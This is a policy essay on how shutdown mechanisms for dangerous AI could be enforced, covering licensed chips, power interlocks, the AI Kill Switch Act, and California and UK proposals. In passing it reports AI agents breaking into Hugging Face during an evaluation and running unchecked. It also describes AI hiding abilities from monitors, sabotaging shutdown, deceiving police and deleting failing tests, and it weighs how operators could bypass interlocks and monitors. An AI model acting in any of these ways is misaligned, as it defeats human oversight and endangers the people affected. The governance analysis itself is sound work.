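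Progress on building the device has been modest. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) mentions work on a demonstration unit made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000, most of it for the AI processor. The unit was not meant to meet all of the paper's security requirements. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also refers to a prototype that measures power use from outside the chip.

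Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. But they estimated that if a manufacturer built it into new chips, those chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones in frontier AI development. Even if work had begun when they finished the report in April 2025, the new chips would not have displaced the old ones until some time between the end of 2028 and early 2033. Adding FlexHEG to existing hardware would be faster, but it might also be easier to remove.

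Outside assessments in 2026 were cautious. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) listed on-chip metering, a category that includes FlexHEG, among the mechanisms that need more research and lack working prototypes. Ansari thinks a single processor in an enclosure is easier to protect physically than thousands of blocks spread over a chip, but notes that the single processor is also a single point of failure. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) repeats a finding that hardware enforcement mostly consists of "policy proposals rather than buildable microarchitecture".

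Supporters mostly conclude that someone should fund the research. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* recommends an open, publicly backed programme. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes FlexHEG as conceptual and recommends developing simpler offline licensing at the same time. That seems sensible, though offline licensing would probably leave more power with a single issuer.

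The mathematics of quorums is well understood, but there is no public sign that anyone has tried one on AI hardware with several governments holding the keys.

### Who pays for a shutdown

Honest people may also fail to use a switch because, as Vermeer told Hall, shutting down a system is costly.

Suppose a company earns $2 an hour from each of 100,000 chips. A full shutdown would cost it $4.8 million a day in revenue, plus any compensation to customers. If only one alarm in 100 is real, a manager who stops the chips every time will have to explain 99 unnecessary losses, while one who always waits will look sensible until the real alarm. Mark Nitzberg made the related point to Hall that people might have to decide before they had all the information.

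Under a fail-closed licence, the company can no longer protect its revenue by doing nothing. Petrie and Aarne suggest that renewal could depend on auditors receiving evidence that the company has followed the rules. The company would then have a strong commercial reason to keep good records and answer questions quickly, whereas with a stop button it might prefer to avoid scrutiny.

The difficult decision moves to the licence issuer, whose incentives aren't much better. Thousands of customers will notice within hours if an official wrongly refuses a renewal, but a wrongly granted one may do no visible harm for years, or ever. Officials will therefore be tempted to renew unless they have an overwhelming reason not to.

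Repetition makes this worse. An official who signs 500 renewals a month will sign 60,000 in ten years. If only one of those applications is dangerous, an official who approves them all without reading them will be right 99.998% of the time. That record will look excellent even though the licence provided no protection against the dangerous application.

The US debt ceiling shows how people can treat a fail-closed rule in practice. Once the government reaches a legal limit on its debt, it can't borrow more unless Congress acts. Congress has raised, extended or redefined the limit more than 75 times since 1960, often with little fuss. But when politicians have thought they could gain by refusing, they have used the threat of a default to win concessions. After the standoff in 2011, Standard & Poor's cut the country's credit rating.

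It would help if a refusal were less disruptive. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* argues that a complete shutdown is too drastic for many threats, and proposes chips that normally run at full speed but slow down when necessary. An official with doubts might be willing to slow a data centre for a day but not to stop it. Slowing the chips would be less useful against an AI system that could still do serious damage at reduced speed.

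The authority could also test whether its key holders were reviewing applications carefully. Some airport scanners insert fake weapons into images of real luggage and record whether the screener notices. A licensing authority could occasionally send its key holders a fake data centre application that they ought to refuse. If four out of five signed it, the authority would discover the problem before a real applicant exploited it.

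## Whether human force is removed or only moved

A key holder can stop a data centre by declining to sign its next licence, without sending anybody there. But the chips will stop only if their manufacturer built in the licence check, and manufacturers have little commercial reason to do that unless a government requires it. A manufacturer that refused would face a fine, then a court order, then officers at the factory. An AI company that refuses to stop a model faces much the same sequence today.

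There is a good argument that shutdown mechanisms don't replace human enforcers, and only move their work to an earlier time and a different place.

### What somebody has to enforce beforehand

| Mechanism | What a government must enforce before a crisis | Who might refuse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed chips | Makers install the check, and nobody smuggles in chips without it | Chip companies, smugglers, countries outside the scheme |
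| Power and network cutoffs | Owners fit them and let inspectors in | Every data-centre owner |
| Automatic shutdown | Developers monitor all their work and leave the monitors on | Every developer |

Under licensing, customs officers would mainly need to catch chips without the licence check. At first that would be nearly every chip in the world, but the number would fall as old chips wore out, provided that no factory kept making chips without the check. Cutoffs don't get easier to enforce in this way, because each new data centre needs its own.

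Income tax withholding is a precedent for moving force to an earlier stage. Since 1943, US employers have had to withhold the tax from their workers' wages. Officials still prosecute employers who keep the money, but they need to use much less force because they don't have to pursue each worker for a year's tax after the worker has spent it.

### Why earlier should be easier

The best reply to the argument is that a government has more time before a crisis than during one. If it argues with a chip factory for a month, the worst result is probably a month of late deliveries, but a month spent arguing with a company whose AI is breaking into hospitals would be a disaster. The government can also put pressure on the factory without sending anyone to it, by banning the sale of chips that lack the check.

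There are also far fewer chip factories than data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* puts the number of highly advanced chip factories in the dozens. Suppose there are 40 factories and 4,000 data centres, and that inspecting a factory takes five days and inspecting a data centre takes one. Visiting every factory once a quarter would take 800 days a year, or four inspectors working 200 days each. Visiting every data centre as often would take 80 inspectors. But a factory inspection can't show what happens to a chip after it leaves, so some of those 80 would still be needed.

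Companies can cheat even when regulators have few factories to watch. Regulators had only a few dozen large carmakers to oversee, yet Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests before the scandal broke in 2015. The company later pleaded guilty in a US court, and some of its staff went to prison. The rule applied at the factory, before anyone drove the cars, but enforcing it still required prosecutors.

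A bigger difficulty is that governments may not want to act while it is easy. *Technical Requirements* (July 2025) suggests that it may take an emergency to make them worried enough to act. It also cites a forecast that computing power suitable for AI would grow tenfold in two years. If that is right, a government that waits two years before requiring licences will have ten times as much unlicensed computing power to deal with.

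The reply therefore works best for licensed chips and less well for power interlocks. It hardly works for automatic shutdown, because a developer can switch off its own monitors at any time, so somebody has to keep checking that they are still on.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act covers

US lawmakers have so far mostly proposed ordinary government enforcement. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Lieu wanted the government to have "clear authority and process" for shutting down rogue models (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

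Under the text before the US Congress, the rules would apply to AI systems developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company would have to follow them if it ran such a system or a product containing one, offered it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency, would update these definitions every year. Purely personal, academic or non-commercial use would be exempt.

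A covered company would have to be able to:

- stop the system from producing output;
- cut off its users;
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the whole system down.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving customers to an earlier version.

The emergency power depends on a "covered incident". This can be sabotage of a lawful shutdown instruction, or unintended behaviour by the system that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of damage. A system hiding its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism also counts. The last type is loss of control, meaning the system pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend.

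That last definition is very broad. A coding agent that deletes a failing test instead of fixing the bug is arguably pursuing an unintended goal, but the Secretary of Homeland Security should not need to intervene. The bill guards against such intervention mainly by requiring any order to be proportionate to the incident.

The definition may also be too narrow, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The incident that inspired the bill, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, happened during a cybersecurity evaluation. Under the bill, red-teaming takes place in a controlled environment, so that exclusion presumably doesn't apply once agents have escaped. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so a company's lawyers could at least argue that the definition wouldn't cover the break-in.

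### From the order to the courtroom

An emergency order would go like this:

1. The Secretary consults the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that a covered incident has occurred, and orders the company to act.
2. The company obeys as soon as practicable, preserves the model and its records, warns users where it can, and confirms that it has finished.
3. Officials verify this through an audit, the system's own data, an on-site inspection or some other forensic review.
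4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the answer is no.
5. The company can also ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, if it does so within 60 days.

The Secretary must give the company notice and a chance to be heard before imposing the fine for defiance, which can be up to $20 million a day. The limit for breaking the bill's other rules is $2 million a day. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $20 million is about 15 times what it earns from the system in a day. For one that earns $50 billion a year, it is about 15% of a day's revenue, and the company might decide to pay.

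The Attorney General can also sue, but the bill doesn't let officials enter a building and turn off the servers themselves. The inspection in step 3 comes after a company says it has obeyed. The last resort is therefore a judge, who depends on US marshals to enforce court orders.

The bill would still be useful because it would require companies to have a working switch before an emergency and settle which official can order them to use it. But the switch would belong to the company, and the bill wouldn't make it fail-closed.

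### Cases the bill would miss

The bill would probably not cover Colgan and colleagues' imaginary cybersecurity agent, because the mid-sized company that runs it is unlikely to earn $500 million a year from it. The bill may well cover the developer of the original model, but ordering that developer to act would achieve nothing, because it has no control over the adapted version.

Officials might also hear about an incident too late. A company would have 15 days after becoming aware of an incident to report it. Lieu's office says OpenAI's models operated unchecked for four days, so a company could report a similar incident more than a week after it ended and still meet the deadline.

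Oddly, the bill also doesn't count a violation caused by a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That is reasonable for a form filed late, but much less so for a shutdown switch that fails when somebody needs it.

The U.S. Congress's official record lists the bill as introduced in the House, and Feldgoise and colleagues still counted it among recent proposals on 12 November. They also cite a Senate bill, S. 5417, and a kill-switch bill from Representative Thomas Kean, and note that some of the proposals would let officials order that a switch be used. Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again.

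### California asks for a demonstration

California may move sooner. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, gave state officials until 16 November to report on whether it was feasible and useful to require a kill switch for frontier models, with an independent organisation checking regularly that it works. The order did not itself require a switch, though it is sometimes described as doing so.

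The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out on 18 November. It recommends that companies have verified procedures for shutting down their models, and that the state be able to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state's power is for cases where companies refuse to contain a system themselves, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). Developers of large systems would have to show that they can shut them down.

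A demonstration is a good idea, but it can only show that a company is able to stop its model. A company that has refused to contain a dangerous system may also refuse the state's order, and California would then presumably have to go to court. The state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in during the week the report came out, about four months after the break-in happened. Judges can issue temporary orders within a day or so when a case is urgent, so that delay isn't a fair measure of how fast a court can act, but someone still has to bring the case and explain what is going on.

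The independent auditors may have divided loyalties. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors itself. It also recommends cutting the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. That would at least have brought in officials halfway through a four-day incident, if the company had noticed it at the start.

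None of this is law. Lost Coast Outpost reports that legislators can introduce new bills when they return on 7 December, and that the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promises to move quickly on "real shutdown authority". Newsom's order gives officials until May 2027 to publish the criteria for independent checkers, so a switch could become compulsory before anyone is licensed to test it.

### Britain and the switch abroad

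On 14 September, the British Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and strong sanctions. The committee focused mostly on harms such as discrimination and intrusive surveillance, and its main proposals are conventional regulation, with penalties for companies that break the rules.

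Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, put forward the British kill-switch proposal. Kelly (2026) reported in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* that Clement-Jones's amendment to a cybersecurity bill would create emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI systems, and that he also wanted the government to be able to shut down data centres when national security was at risk.

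The government rejected the idea within days. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes a BBC report in which the Cabinet Office said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off", because blocking a model domestically wouldn't stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that switching off access would do little to protect people from superintelligent systems built in the United States.

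A British switch can't stop an American model, but this is a much weaker argument against the power over data centres. If a dangerous system is running in Slough, it matters a great deal whether British officials can turn it off, even if there is another copy in Virginia.

Two months later, a committee of MPs disagreed with the government. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of powers to restrict or halt an AI system's deployment among ten critical gaps in British AI safety. It acknowledges that companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, beyond the reach of British law, and the committee is gathering evidence on an international convention. The government's AI Security Institute tests models, but it isn't a regulator and depends on companies' voluntary cooperation.

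### When the law has no plug to pull

Colgan and colleagues would probably see a gap in most of these proposals. They argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would carry out the decision. An official with clear authority to order a shutdown may still have no lawful way to make it happen quickly if the company doesn't cooperate.

The Brown paper finds a different legal problem at each of the later steps on its ladder. If a data centre's operator refuses to shut down, a court order could compel it to, but getting one would take time. To cut the network connection, officials would have to rely on legal powers that Colgan and colleagues call "ill-suited, untested, or both".

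Officials can't quickly cut off the electricity either because, as Heatmap explains, the grid's rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site, or for a machine in one building that is harming people thousands of miles away.

Ordinary enforcement also depends on having someone whom officials can order to act. Colgan and colleagues point out that in cases of criminal misuse and ordinary breakdowns, that person is the owner. When an AI system is out of control, its owner may be willing to obey but unable to.

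This is the strongest argument for moving enforcement earlier. If the law had already required data centres to fit an interlock that cut the power when a set condition was met, nobody would need to find the legal authority that night. The owner could have challenged the requirement in court years before, when a delay did no harm. But a legislature would have to pass that law, and the bills in Washington and the recommendations in California are mainly about developers and their models, not the wiring of data centres.

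### When another country refuses

All of this assumes that the dangerous system is within the jurisdiction of the government's courts. *Technical Requirements* examines what governments would need for a halt across several countries. Every plan it considers requires substantial control over computing power, whether by tracking chips, restricting their manufacture or monitoring data centres. Most also require keeping powerful models from being leaked or openly released, because copies that have spread may be impossible to control.

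The paper grades how ready each measure is:

| Measure | Readiness |
| --- | --- |
| Tracking chip shipments through makers and distributors | High |
| Periodic inspections of data centres | High |
| Monitoring or restricting use at the data centre | High |
| Inspecting chip factories | Medium |
| Tracking a chip's location through its own hardware | Low |
| Checking that new chips contain the agreed controls | Low |
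| Restricting a chip's use through its own hardware | Low |

"Low" means that a measure has no working prototype and that important parts of it are still undefined. So inspectors are ready now, but the chips that might replace some of them still need to be developed. The grades are from July 2025. El-Hadedy has since built a small prototype of a hardware gate, but it is still far from a chip that rival governments would trust.

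If a country refuses to take part, no court can compel it to. *Technical Requirements* says that one state might, as a last resort, be able to stop the production of new AI chips alone, and that this possibility might persuade rivals to negotiate. It also describes a plan by Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter each other from building destabilising AI by threatening to sabotage it. For a system that has already spread beyond data centres, the paper suggests research into electromagnetic weapons, cyberweapons and shutting down parts of the electricity grid, but says it is unclear whether stopping such a system is technically feasible. These measures would need more force than sending marshals to a data centre, and some could start a war.

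Chip licences could avoid some of this. If a country depended on imported chips with 28-day licences and then broke the agreement, its chips would all be off within a month, without soldiers crossing the border. This is probably the clearest case of a mechanism replacing force. But a government that expected to break the agreement would have good reason to stockpile unlicensed chips beforehand or build its own factories. A country that already makes its own advanced chips could leave out the licence check.

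### If nobody could send officers

Suppose the mechanisms are already in place when a crisis begins, but the police and armed forces are unavailable, perhaps because the AI system has deceived them or because they depend on it. The authority still refuses to renew licences, and nobody can force a data centre's operator to do anything. The table gives rough guesses at what would happen.

| Mechanism | If the operator accepts the shutdown | If the operator fights it |
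| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip with a 28-day licence | Stops within 28 days and stays off | The same, perhaps for months or years, until someone defeats the checks or gets hold of the keys |
| Chip with a one-minute heartbeat | Stops within a minute and stays off | The same |
| Power interlock behind the batteries | Stops almost at once and stays off | Stops almost at once, but staff might restore power within hours or days |
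| Network cutoff | Isolated almost at once | Staff might reconnect it within hours |
| Disconnection by a willing utility | Stops at once, or when the batteries are empty | Runs for a day or two on stored fuel, and longer with deliveries |
| Automatic shutdown | Stops within seconds or minutes if the monitor notices | May never stop, because the operator can turn off the monitor |
| Government order | Stops as soon as the company obeys | Keeps running |

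The right column is the real test, because the good results in the middle column depend on a cooperative operator, who could have turned the system off anyway. Only the licensed chips do well in the right column. An operator who has a good electrician and does not fear inspection or arrest can eventually bypass a device in their own building, but restoring a chip's licence requires a signature from someone else, possibly in another country.

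Interlocks and network cutoffs would still delay a defiant operator. A few hours might be enough to warn hospitals and banks or to change stolen passwords. These measures might hold for much longer against an AI system with no human helpers.

With licensed chips, the key holders would need protection from anyone who tried to threaten them into signing, and the police would normally provide it. Spreading the key holders across several countries would help. The authority would also have to keep renewing everyone else's licences. If its staff stopped coming to work, chips in hospitals would shut down within 28 days along with the dangerous ones.

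The effect would also wear off. If the police disappeared, a company would need years to design and produce an unlicensed chip, but a factory could return to an older design without the check much sooner, perhaps within months. Smugglers could move the chips freely. The millions of chips bought before licensing began would have kept running throughout.

If the police came back after six weeks, they would probably find that the licensed chips were off, operators had bypassed any interlocks they wanted to, and the old chips were still running.
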